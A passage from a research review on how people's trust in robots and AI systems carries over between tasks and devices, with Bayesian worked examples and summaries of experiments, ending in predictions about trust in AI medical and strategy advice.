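The predictions are only as good as the measure of similarity between tasks. In one example, the robot navigates around obstacles but fails to pick up a lemon. The combined model sensibly predicts trust of 0.86 that it can go to the table and 0.61 that it can pick up a banana. But it also predicts trust of 0.83 that the robot can "navigate to the moon", because the description resembles those of other navigation tasks.

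People generalise more than a robot's ability. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) had 400 people decide whether to let a simulated drone choose where to go or give up points to steer it themselves. Half believed that another person was flying the drone, and the main analysis covers the 200 who believed it was a robot. Participants first watched the drone search for targets in different kinds of weather, which showed its capability and willingness to take risks. They then made the same decision for mapping, which needed the same skill in bad weather, and for fire-fighting, which needed a different skill but involved similar risks, without seeing results for either new task.

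Ratings of the drone's capability differed by 14 points out of 100 between searching and mapping, and by 17 between searching and fire-fighting. Ratings of its appetite for risk differed by 22 points between searching and mapping, and by 16 between searching and fire-fighting. Judgments of capability and intention therefore carried over separately, each more strongly to the task where it was relevant. However, the gap between 14 and 17 points is small, given how little taking photographs in the rain has in common with putting out fires. Participants had no results to correct their estimates, and they seem to have applied much of their estimate of one skill to the other.

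### From one device to another

Soh's participants judged whether they would trust a robot they had already watched with new tasks. Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-device trust transfer*, tested whether success also raises trust in a different machine. They recruited 600 people online and split them evenly among six conditions. Everyone watched an animated self-driving car park successfully between four cones, and rated a second device before and after the video. For half the participants, this device was a self-driving truck that had to park. For the rest, it was a drone that had to carry luggage through a city. Participants had not yet seen the second device perform its task in the main part of the experiment, although the instructions had included examples of success and failure.

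The groups also differed in who appeared to operate the devices. One group saw no operator. Another saw a different cartoon agent floating above each device, with its own name, colour and voice. The third saw a single agent move from the car to the second device.

Participants rated their trust on two seven-point scales, one for whether the robot could be trusted and one for whether the task would succeed. Average ratings on both scales rose in all six conditions after the car parked. The effects were clear (partial eta squared of .12 for trust in the robot and .11 for expected success) and about the same for the truck and the drone (p = .96 and p = .79).

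The lack of a difference conflicts with Soh and colleagues' finding that trust transfers more between similar tasks. Some of Okuoka's participants said they thought of both tasks as automatic driving, so the drone may not have seemed very different from the car. Okuoka and colleagues also did not check whether participants realised that the second device was a separate machine.

Trust in the second robot rose more when one agent moved between the devices than when each device had its own agent (p = .023). Neither group differed significantly from the group without agents. The type of agent explained only about 1% of the variation in how much trust changed and had no significant effect on whether people expected the task to succeed. Separate identities may therefore slightly limit the spread of success. This is consistent with the smart-home experiment, where trust in the working lights rose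 only when they shared a voice.

Okuoka's experiment lacked a group that rated the second device twice without seeing the car succeed. Ratings may have risen because people became more comfortable with the task or guessed what the researchers expected. Adding a group that watched a neutral video would show how much of the rise came from the car's success. A group that watched the car hit a cone would allow a direct comparison with failure, which Okuoka and colleagues list as future work.

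### Success and failure in the same experiment

Few researchers have directly compared how success and failure spread. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) examined how an algorithm's poor performance affects people's willingness to use unrelated algorithms, so its results concern only the spread of failure. Soh's participants saw either successes or failures, but the researchers' hypotheses were about similarity and difficulty, not about which outcome spreads further.

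Hei, Gioumatzidou and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Cross-Agent Trust Transfer*, tested success and failure in the same study. Participants completed three drawings with two robots: a small humanoid that gave either accurate or inaccurate advice, and a mechanical arm that carried out actions either reliably or unreliably. Accurate advice raised trust in the arm as well as in the humanoid, while inaccurate advice did not change trust in the arm.

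This result is the opposite of what the aviation studies might lead one to expect. Participants could see the arm's work, but that doesn't readily explain the difference, because it should have limited the influence of good advice as well as bad. Perhaps they blamed only the adviser for bad advice but credited both robots with good results. The robots' different roles would make that natural, whereas people have no such basis for dividing responsibility among eight identical gauges. Bad advice may also have had an effect that the experiment failed to detect. One short conference paper can't establish that success generally spreads further than failure, but it is evidence against the idea that only failure spreads.

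### A Bayesian illustration

A small calculation on an invented example can show how a careful reasoner would respond to one success. The example resembles a two-task version of Soh's Gaussian process that uses scores instead of successes and failures.

A hypothetical user rates an AI system from 0 to 100 on two abilities, writing code (A) and giving medical advice (B). Before seeing any results, the user expects both to be about 50, with a standard deviation of 20, so they think each has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying between 30 and 70. They also believe the abilities are correlated, meaning that a system better than expected at one tends to be better than expected at the other.

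The user then tests the system's code and observes a score of 90. The test is imperfect, with an error whose standard deviation is 10. Bayes' rule gives:

weight on the test = 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8

rise in A = 0.8 × (90 − 50) = 32

rise in B = believed correlation × 32

The estimate of A rises to 82. If the user believes the correlation is 0.3, the estimate of B rises by 9.6 to 59.6. If they believe it is 0.9, the estimate of B rises by 28.8 to 78.8, although they have seen no medical advice.

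A score of 10 for the code would have lowered both estimates by the same amounts. In this model, a success spreads as far as a failure when both differ from the user's expectation by the same amount.

Success and failure can spread very differently depending on what the user expects. If the user had expected both abilities to be 80, a score of 90 would raise the estimate of A by only 8 and, at a correlation of 0.3, that of B by 2.4. A score of 10 would lower them by 56 and 16.8, seven times as much. People who expect an aid to work learn little from seeing it do so, which may partly explain why failures had such large effects in the aviation experiments. For someone who expects little of AI, an impressive success could spread further than a failure. Researchers could test this by leading people to expect either good or poor performance before showing them a success or a failure.

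Direct evidence about B corrects a mistaken estimate. In the next table, the system's medical advice is worse than the user first expected. Checks of the advice score 40 on average, each with the same error as the code test.

| What the user has observed | Estimate of B, believed correlation 0.3 | Estimate of B, believed correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 |
| One test of A, score 90 | 59.6 | 78.8 |
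| The same, plus one check of B | 44.2 | 56.1 |
| The same, plus five checks of B | 41.0 | 44.8 |
| The same, plus ten checks of B | 40.5 | 42.6 |

The two users' estimates are 19 points apart after one test of the code, but only two points apart after ten checks of the medical advice, when the assumed correlation hardly matters. The first poor result for B also lowers the estimate of A, from 82 to about 70 at a correlation of 0.9 but by only one point at 0.3. Contagion and upward spread are therefore the same process in this model.

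People respond to direct evidence of a robot's reliability, at least within one task. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot moving objects and had them bet money on either the robot or a coin toss after each one. People saw the robot as less reliable after it failed, and as more reliable again after they watched it succeed.

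Further tests of the code can't replace checks of the medical advice. Suppose the user never gets to check the advice and the code keeps scoring 90. The estimate of A approaches 90, and the estimate of B approaches 62 for the first user, who assumes a correlation of 0.3, and 86 for the second, who assumes 0.9. The standard deviation for B never falls below 19.1 for the first user or 8.7 for the second, so even a thousand successful programs would leave the first user almost as unsure about the medical advice as at the start.

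The second user ends up quite confident in a high estimate. If the true ability is 40, the estimate is 46 points too high, and the user considers a value as low as 40 practically impossible. No one could find the mistake by inspecting the code.

### Reasonable and mistaken generalisation

Letting one ability affect an estimate of another is not in itself an error, though some researchers treat it as one. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), which reports an experiment on a multipurpose AI assistant, takes it as rational for people to reset their beliefs completely when they start a new task. Participants who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher in fact started the next with a belief about 3 points higher, as the model predicts for people who believe the two abilities have a correlation of 0.3. A complete reset would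 be rational only if success at one task were no evidence about the other. The researchers had set the assistant's accuracy on each task, but participants could not know how they had set it.

In the model, generalisation can go wrong in two ways. The user may assume the wrong correlation, or may ignore evidence about B.

The right correlation depends on how the abilities vary together across many systems, so estimating it requires scoring a range of systems on both. A user who has only one system and can check only one ability cannot estimate it this way. They must rely on what they know about how such systems work, or on how similar the tasks seem. The prediction about navigating to the moon shows that apparent similarity can be badly misleading.

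Okuoka's participants knew little about the second device, so it was reasonable for them to trust it somewhat more after the car succeeded. An equal rise in trust for the truck and the drone is harder to justify, since skill at parking is presumably better evidence about another vehicle that parks than about an aircraft. Contagion is also harder to defend in the gauge experiments with feedback than in the passenger surveys, because only the gauge experiments gave people direct evidence about the other aids.

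Reasonable trust can still be poorly calibrated. The user who correctly assumes a correlation of 0.3 and settles on 62 has reasoned well, but trusts the medical advice too much if the true ability is 40. Another user might assume the wrong correlation and reach the right number by luck. An experimenter who finds that people overestimate an untested ability therefore can't conclude that they reasoned badly without knowing how strongly they believed the abilities were correlated.

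### What the model leaves out

The illustration weights successes and failures equally, although failures tend to change trust more. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reviews robot research that shows the same pattern. If failures counted double in the example, then at a correlation of 0.3, a code score of 10 would lower the estimate of B by 19.2 points, while a score of 90 would still raise it by 9.6. High expectations could produce a similar imbalance even if people were not especially sensitive to failure, so an experimenter has to measure expectations before attributing the imbalance to a bias.

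Task difficulty is missing too. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, cite evidence that operators judge automation more harshly for failing at easy tasks than at hard ones. This can be sensible, because failure at an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability, and success at a hard one is stronger evidence of high ability. But people can misjudge which tasks a machine finds hard. Someone who sees a system solve a difficult equation may assume that it can easily answer a question they consider simple, even if the two require different abilities.

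The model leaves out emotion, although in the passenger surveys, feelings about the flight accounted for much of the link between a failure and distrust. According to George Mason University, whose researchers contributed to a study in *Science Robotics*, people responded to a socially engaging robot's mistakes as they would to a social betrayal. A person who feels betrayed might distrust everything the robot does, even where its record is good.

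The model also does not represent what people think a machine is trying to do. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* that computational models usually reduce trust to reliability and so miss the process and purpose that Lee and See described. In Xie's experiment, people who preferred risky choices were more willing to let the drone decide if they thought it preferred them too, and a model based only on overall trust predicted these decisions less well. Judgements of conduct can also spread between machines. In the first experiment of *The AI Double Standard* (2024), with 720 participants, an immoral act by one chatbot or human assistant worsened people's moral view of the whole group it belonged to. A user might therefore reject a system's medical advice because they doubt that the system serves their interests, even if they believe its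 skill at coding carries over to medicine.

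## Experiments on how people generalise from one AI ability to another

In the Bayesian illustration, a good score for code raised the estimate of an AI system's medical advice by about 10 or 29 points, depending on how strongly the user believed the two abilities were correlated. Several experiments have measured people's actual beliefs about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An AI's successes and failures both changed what people expected of it on other questions, though often only slightly. There is less evidence on whether people act on those expectations.

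*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. That belief would produce the larger of the two rises.

### From one question to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such judgements. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions covered 79 tasks, including mathematics, law, business, literature and reasoning puzzles.

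In a pilot survey with randomly paired questions, most people did not change their estimates. Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model to find pairs more likely to change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs. The share of changed estimates in the full data therefore overstates how often people generalise between two questions picked at random.

When people generalised, they did so fairly predictably. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, a model given both questions scored 0.81 at predicting whether someone would revise their estimate. A model given only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. The first model predicted, for example, that a wrong answer about chemistry would change people's expectations about metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom would not change their expectations about arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024),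 in *Human Learning about AI*, summarise the pattern by saying that people draw inferences from maths to physics but not to literature.

People revised their estimates more often after wrong answers than after right ones. For randomly drawn pairs, the model predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. High expectations alone could produce this imbalance, as a Bayesian example shows. Suppose someone is 80% confident in an AI, on evidence equivalent to eight right answers out of ten. One more right answer raises the estimate to 9 in 11, or 81.8%, while a wrong one lowers it to 8 in 11, or 72.7%. If a third of that change carries over to another subject, the estimate there rises by 0.6 percentage points or falls by 2.4.

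Most people would round a rise of 0.6 points down to zero, so the unchanged estimates in the pilot don't show that people consider most subjects unrelated. A single answer may have been too little evidence to change their estimates. This could reconcile the pilot with the strong correlations that people expected in the 2023 experiment.

Vafa and colleagues also scored how well people's expectations matched the abilities of eight real models. For users who rely on an AI if they think it is at least 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. For users who require 99% confidence, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

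That reversal is smaller than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be about the questions a model gets wrong, and that confidence was a little over 60% for all eight models. The score also does not reflect how many questions each model gets wrong, and the larger models generally got fewer wrong. All eight models are now out of date, so their ranking is mainly of historical interest.

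People who saw a right answer to a question about Hume's moral philosophy became more confident that the AI could tell which of two acts was clearly wrong. But knowing what a philosopher wrote is a different ability from judging a case, and Llama-2, one of the eight models, got the philosophy question right and the moral judgement wrong.

### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people judge an AI much as they would judge a student taking a test, learning most from successes on hard problems and failures on easy ones. In an invented example, a strong system solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak system solves 80% and 20%. Someone who thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak should revise that judgement as follows.

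| What the person sees | Chance that the system is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| It solves an easy problem | 54% |
| It solves a hard problem | 75% |
| It fails a hard problem | 33% |
| It fails an easy problem | 20% |

This reasoning works only if "hard" means hard for the system. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people instead judge difficulty by what is hard for humans, a tendency they call human projection. They tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. The 2023 version of ChatGPT they used got 82% right, and did about as well on problems people found hard as on those they found easy.

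In one experiment, 911 people predicted how ChatGPT would do on a selection of these problems. They put its chance of success at around 90% on the easiest and 65% on the hardest. These estimates were too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones.

Participants next gave an estimate for one hard problem, saw how ChatGPT had done on another problem, and gave a second estimate. As predicted, a success raised the estimate more when people found the solved problem hard, and a failure lowered it more when they found the failed problem easy. The fitted results imply that success on one of the hardest problems raised the estimate by about 13 points more than success on one of the easiest. Failure on an easy problem lowered it by about five points more than failure on a hard one.

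The larger effect for successes may also be due to similarity between problems. The problem that people had to predict was always hard, so it was more like the hard problems ChatGPT had solved than the easy ones. People may have generalised from one hard problem to another without drawing any conclusion about overall ability. Similarity cannot explain the result for failures, because failure on an easy problem lowered the estimate more than failure on a hard one, even though the easy problem was less like the one people had to predict. The failures are therefore better evidence for Dreyfuss and Raux's explanation, although the effect was smaller.

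Participants could reasonably expect ChatGPT to struggle more with harder problems, since they had no evidence that it didn't. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore ran another experiment in which 117 people could learn from experience. Humans were right on 78% of problems marked blue and 23% of those marked green, while the AI was right on 66% of each. Participants made 60 choices between a human and the AI, learned after each whether their choice had succeeded, and then decided which to use for ten more problems of each colour.

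The best plan was to use humans for blue problems and the AI for green ones, which would give an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using the AI for everything. When Dreyfuss and Raux gave the AI a name and a human-like description and had it type out its answers, 34% of participants chose it for everything and 55% chose the best plan. When they presented it as a "black box", those shares were 15% and 73%. Success on the hard problems seems to have led some people to use the AI where humans were better, and human-like presentation made that mistake more common.

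The way people judged ChatGPT in 2023 might still matter, even though the details of its performance then mostly don't. If people still reason this way, an AI that solves a problem few humans could will gain more trust than one that does routine work correctly.

Later research also found people judging AI by human standards. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that had to mark people near railway tracks. Ratings fell by about 30 points when it missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 points more when it missed someone a human would easily have seen. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a similar pattern when people predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Their average predictions were closer to what humans chose than to what GPT-4o chose.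 People may therefore also wrongly expect AI to resemble humans when it gives advice that depends on preferences and has no single right answer.

### From one algorithm to another

A failure can also affect what people expect of AI systems they have never seen in use. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with 3,724 people, mostly about mistakes in government services. Participants read about an algorithm or a person that had miscalculated benefits or wrongly accused people of fraud. They then rated how likely another algorithm or person doing the same kind of job elsewhere was to make mistakes, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

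| Failure, and where the other algorithm or person worked | People | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, Arkansas to Kentucky | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security, United Kingdom to Arkansas | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Fraud checks, Michigan to participant's own state | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits, Michigan to Arkansas | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 |

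In every case, participants thought another algorithm was more likely to fail than another person. Participants in the fraud-check sample had a background in technology, so the difference was not limited to people who know little about it. In the study of unemployment benefits, scores on a test of AI knowledge did not predict how strongly people generalised.

These comparisons alone can't show how far the effect of the failure spread, because every group read about a failure. Participants might have expected more mistakes from algorithms even without reading about one. Another study, with 403 people, partly answers this objection. Longoni and colleagues told half of them that states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common. This lowered the rating for another algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, about the same as for another person. (The article calls this an increase, but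 its averages show a fall.) A general dislike of algorithms would not have disappeared when people learned that algorithms differ.

The explanation about contractors worked, whereas different colours and wing shapes had failed with drones. This may be because a different contractor is a good reason to expect different software. But two chatbots with different names may run on the same language model, in which case a mistake by one is strong evidence about the other.

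Human oversight also lowered the rating, from 5.39 for an algorithm working alone to 4.30 for one that assisted a person. Longoni and colleagues conclude that oversight stopped the failure from spreading. But participants may have expected the second algorithm to make just as many mistakes and the person to catch them.

Moral judgements spread even more widely. In the second experiment of *The AI Double Standard*, 684 participants judged a named assistant that acted immorally at work. They thought worse of AIs in general when the assistant was an AI, but not of humans in general when it was human. Giving the AI its own name was therefore not enough to stop people from judging other AIs by its actions. However, the experiment measured moral judgements, and people can think an AI immoral without doubting its accuracy.

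Biswas and colleagues describe a related finding by Richardson and colleagues. People used several algorithms for forecasting and sorting, and poor performance by one made them less willing to use the others, even though the algorithms were unrelated. All of this evidence concerns failure, so it can't show whether one AI's success would raise trust in other AIs, including those of the same brand.

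### One assistant, three tasks

None of these experiments had people use an AI for code or mathematics and then for medical, policy or strategic advice. Biswas and colleagues came closest, with a study in which 240 people used one simulated AI assistant for three kinds of task. The assistant was right 30% of the time when it checked grammar, 60% when it planned a day's travel and 90% when it answered questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, in random order. In each trial, they could answer for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

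About three tenths of a difference in belief carried over to the next task. If one person finished the first task believing the AI was right 30% of the time and another believed it was right 90% of the time, their beliefs would be about 18 percentage points apart at the start of the next.

Some of that difference could come from temperament, since an optimist may give high estimates for every task. The main analysis allowed for differences between individuals, but it could not remove them reliably because each person changed task only twice. The random order of the tasks provides better evidence, because it was unrelated to temperament. The AI's actual accuracy on one task predicted what people expected on the next, provided that the analysis left out their stated beliefs, so the AI's record itself probably affected expectations. However, each accuracy level always went with the same task,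 so the experiment can't show whether an equally poor record at another task, such as travel planning, would have affected expectations as much as a poor record at grammar.

Within a task, people changed their estimates only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribed, so a mistaken expectation from an earlier task would take longer to correct. Its effect on behaviour may be modest, however. Participants were more likely to let the AI answer if they thought it was accurate, but the strength of that relationship implies that an 18-point increase in believed accuracy would raise the chance of delegating only from 50% to about 58%. Participants were less likely to delegate when they were more confident in their own ability. Someone who moves from a familiar subject to an unfamiliar one might therefore delegate more, even if they think the AI is no better at the new subject.

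*Mind the Gap!* (2025) reports a similar effect with an AI writing assistant. People's experience with the assistant in one language affected how they used it in another, which could lead them to neglect it in a language where it worked well.

Biswas and colleagues' tasks differ from medical or policy advice mainly in feedback. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could soon discover that the AI was worse at grammar than at questions about pictures. A test closer to real advice would give people feedback on an AI's code, then ask them to use the same AI for medical advice without telling them whether the advice was right. It would also need a control group that saw no code first, to show whether a good coding record raised expectations as much as a bad one lowered them.

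### Predicting, trusting and following

Researchers have measured the spread of trust in three easily confused ways: by asking people to predict how often an AI will be right, by asking them to rate their trust in it, and by observing whether they use it or follow its advice.

Dreyfuss and Raux used all three measures in an experiment on Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real answers that missed the point of a question. The answers were equally useless, but some were closer to what a reasonable person might have said. For example, a question about which car seat to buy might get an answer about where to install one, or about baby food.

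The less reasonable mistakes lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more, and their trust by 75% more. When participants could choose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen the less reasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) went on to use it. All the measures moved in the same direction, but the difference in actual use is based on very few people. Far fewer people used Dewey than chose the link, so even a choice made during an experiment can be a poor predictor of later behaviour.

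In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) focused on whether people followed advice. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The researchers used the fifth to test how much this record affected the assistant's influence.

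When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, they followed the assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People evidently could not judge the assistant's accuracy from the conversations alone.

Even with feedback, successes did little to raise trust. People relied heavily on the assistant from the start and became more cautious only when they learned that it had been wrong. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a success barely changes the trust of someone who already expects it.

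A good record may still have made people easier to mislead. In the first experiment, some participants had an assistant that was right four times and then argued for a false answer. Their confidence moved towards that answer by 46 points on average, compared with 23 points among those whose assistant had been right only half the time. The groups had 24 and 21 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The questions all came from one pool of reasoning problems, so the experiment does not show whether a good record in physics would make people follow advice in another area, such as investment.

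Whether people act on an AI's advice also depends on how serious a mistake would be, so their behaviour doesn't directly measure how accurate they think the advice is. Someone who thinks an AI is 85% likely to be right may follow its advice about a film but not about the dose of a medicine. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interpretive study of how people respond to false statements by chatbots, one participant reported trusting the information completely when a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70% to 80% when it had to be correct. The stakes don't change how accurate the information is, so the participant was probably describing how ready they were to act on it. High stakes could therefore stop people from following an AI's medical advice even if its success at coding had made them think the advice was more accurate.

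### Resistance to AI on subjective tasks

People also trust algorithms more for some kinds of task than for others. Longoni and colleagues review research, including a 2019 article by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, in which people resisted algorithms for tasks that seemed subjective or personally unique. People were more willing to accept algorithms when they wanted objectivity or a numerical estimate. Castelo and colleagues compared trust in human experts and algorithms across tasks ranging from estimating air traffic to recommending music.

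*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reuses 26 of those tasks, but with ratings from language models instead of people. So it can't show whether people still resist algorithms for subjective tasks now that many use chatbots for personal advice.

Smaller studies of current AI also find that trust varies by task. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 participants used one general-purpose AI agent for five tasks. Average trust was 3.85 to 3.95 for three advisory or low-stakes tasks, but 3.10 for drafting an email. Participants also wanted much more strongly to approve the email before the agent acted (4.65, compared with 2.50 to 2.85). The paper concludes that people calibrate trust to each task rather than to the agent as a whole.

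That conclusion does not follow from the averages. Suppose someone trusts an AI at 80 out of 100 for calculations and 40 for relationship advice, and these ratings rise to 90 and 50 after it writes an impressive program. The gap is still 40 points, but the AI's success at coding has raised both ratings. Resistance to AI on subjective tasks can therefore lower trust in its advice without stopping that trust from rising when the AI succeeds at something else. To find out whether it does stop this, researchers would have to measure trust in the advice before and after people see the AI succeed at an objective task.

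## What the findings predict for AI advice on medicine, policy and strategy

No experiment has yet shown people an AI's successes at code or mathematics and then measured how far they follow its advice on medicine, policy or strategy. But research on gauges, pumps, robots and chatbots supports six predictions about what people would do. Some rest on limited evidence, and they don't all point in the same direction.

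### One chatbot with many functions

Muir and Moray found that operators' distrust of a faulty component in the pasteurisation plant did not spread to other components, but distrust of one of the pump's functions did spread to its other function. To its user, a chatbot is a single component that writes code, explains lab results and drafts business plans, so trust could spread between these uses even if people treated AI as the operators treated the plant.

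The comparison may fail because the pump's two functions were hard to tell apart, whereas users can easily tell a bug in a program from a bad answer about a medicine. They can therefore judge the AI's reliability separately in each area if they want to. Muir and Moray's result is also only indirect evidence about whether success in one area raises trust in another, because they tested the spread of distrust.

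An AI aid that looks like one component may also contain several. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, describes Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. Someone who used such a system through one chat window would probably still judge it as a single aid.

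### One name, voice and window

Trust should spread more when one assistant handles both code and advice than when a company offers a separate assistant for each. In Okuoka's experiment, a car's success raised trust in a second robot more when one cartoon agent moved between the two machines than when each had its own agent. In the smart-home experiment, trust in the working lights changed clearly only when all the lights shared a voice.

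However, people trusted those lights more after another one failed. A shared voice may lead people to link the aids without determining whether a failure in one raises or lowers trust in the others. The agents in Okuoka's experiment also had a very small effect. A new name and logo for a medical assistant might therefore make little difference, especially if users know it runs on the same model as the coding assistant.

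### Fast feedback on code, slow feedback on strategy

A programmer can run a test and learn within seconds that a program fails, but a government that follows an AI's advice on housing may wait years for results. By then interest rates and other policies will also have changed, which makes it hard to tell whether the advice was good. Trust that people carry over from coding should therefore last much longer in policy and strategy than in a field where they soon see the right answer.

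In the Bayesian illustration, a user who believed that coding and advice had a correlation of 0.9 put the system's advice at 78.8 after one good coding test. A clear check of the advice that scored 40 then lowered the estimate to 56.1. If the user had instead seen only an ambiguous outcome, which also scored 40 but had an error with a standard deviation of 40 rather than 10, the estimate would have fallen only to 75.7. Sixteen such outcomes would provide as much evidence as one clear check, so a company that entered a new market every two years would need 32 years to collect that much evidence.

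Jones and colleagues likewise found that people followed a consistently wrong assistant much less often if they had learned the correct answers.

The same experiment gives the best reason to doubt that an AI's success at coding would build much trust in the first place. People relied heavily on the assistant from the start, and its successes barely raised their trust. If people keep following an AI's poor advice on strategy because nothing corrects them, their trust may come from a general faith in AI that they had before they saw any of its code.

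Tests can also make code look better than it is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now well out of date, real issues from software projects. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that the model's changes passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the issues, but none of the changes METR reviewed by hand could go into the project as they were. A programmer who looks only at test results may carry over more trust than the code's quality justifies.

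### Coding errors and sound advice

If distrust spreads as it did in the gauge experiments, someone who watches an assistant break a program may then ignore its correct warning about a medicine. Vafa and colleagues' results also suggest that an error in one subject affects trust in another more than a success does, since people revised their expectations more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

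Coding errors may be too ordinary to have this effect. Programmers expect bugs, and when an assistant reads a failed test and corrects the program, they see a failure and a success within a minute. In the Bayesian model, an error that someone expected changes little.

People may keep using AI even if they trust it less. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point out that many developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but adopt them anyway. They criticise software research that equates accepting an AI's code with trusting it, because time pressure and the type of task also affect what people accept.

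People who ask chatbots about their health have reasons to keep doing so that a few bugs would not remove. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults conducted in June. In the survey, 22% said they used chatbots for health because they are free or cheap, and 18% said they did so to get information they were uncomfortable talking about.

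### How different medicine seems from code

Soh's participants generalised more between tasks of the same type than between different types, and people who judged language models also generalised mainly between related subjects. Medicine seems very different from code, which should limit how far an AI's success at one raises trust in it for the other.

Yet Okuoka's participants did not distinguish between a truck and a drone in this way, and *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated. Chatbots may encourage this expectation by answering every question in the same fluent prose.

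People might also judge similarity by the form of an answer. A market analysis with tables and growth forecasts looks more like a programmer's usual work than advice about a prescription does. If people judge this way, success with AI coding would raise trust in AI advice on strategy more than on medicine, even though feedback on strategy advice is poorer. No study has tested this.

A model can still do better at one task than at a similar one. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on indices compiled by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Someone who chose between the two on mathematics alone would pick the one that is weaker at software engineering. The gap is small, though, and both models score highly, so success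 at mathematics is still some evidence of skill at software engineering.

### Experience with and without outcomes

Operators who spent several days with a simulated plant mostly kept their trust specific to each component. Long-term users of an AI might also learn which of its abilities to trust, but only where they find out whether its answers were right. In the Bayesian illustration, only checks of the medical advice itself could correct a mistaken estimate of its reliability.

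People who use AI advice for a long time without learning how it turned out could become more confident in it for no good reason, because they may count an answer that never visibly fails as a success. Among the people in Kikuchi's survey who used chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful. But someone can find an answer helpful without ever learning whether it was correct.

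The evidence that experience helps is also weak, because every multi-day experiment used a process-control task and because feedback in the four-gauge experiment did not prevent system-wide trust.

### A programmer asks about a drug and a market

This hypothetical example shows how several of these predictions could combine. An AI assistant has written 100 small programs for a programmer, and they scored an average of 95 out of 100 on tests. The programmer then asks the assistant whether a new prescription is safe to take with an old one, and later whether their company should start selling in Brazil.

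The table uses the same Bayesian model. The programmer starts with an estimate of 50 for each of the assistant's abilities, and believes that coding ability has a correlation of 0.3 with medical advice and 0.5 with strategy, which seems more like programming. The correct estimates are 85 for medical advice and 50 for strategy. The programmer checks the drug answer against a reliable source, but can judge the strategy advice only by sales in Brazil, which are as ambiguous as the outcome in the earlier calculation.

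| | Medical advice | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before any coding | 50 | 50 |
| Estimate after 100 programs | 63 | 72 |
| Estimate after one check or outcome | 80 | 69 |
| True ability | 85 | 50 |

After the coding, the programmer trusts the assistant more on strategy than on medicine, although it is much better at medicine. One check nearly corrects the programmer's estimate for medicine. The result in Brazil, which may take two years to arrive, lowers the estimate for strategy by only three points.

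The medical estimate improves so quickly because the programmer looked the answer up or asked a pharmacist. Taking the drugs would be a much poorer test. If a combination harms one person in 100 and the assistant wrongly calls it safe, 99 out of 100 people who take it will have no problem, so a programmer who learned only from experience would usually count the wrong answer as correct.

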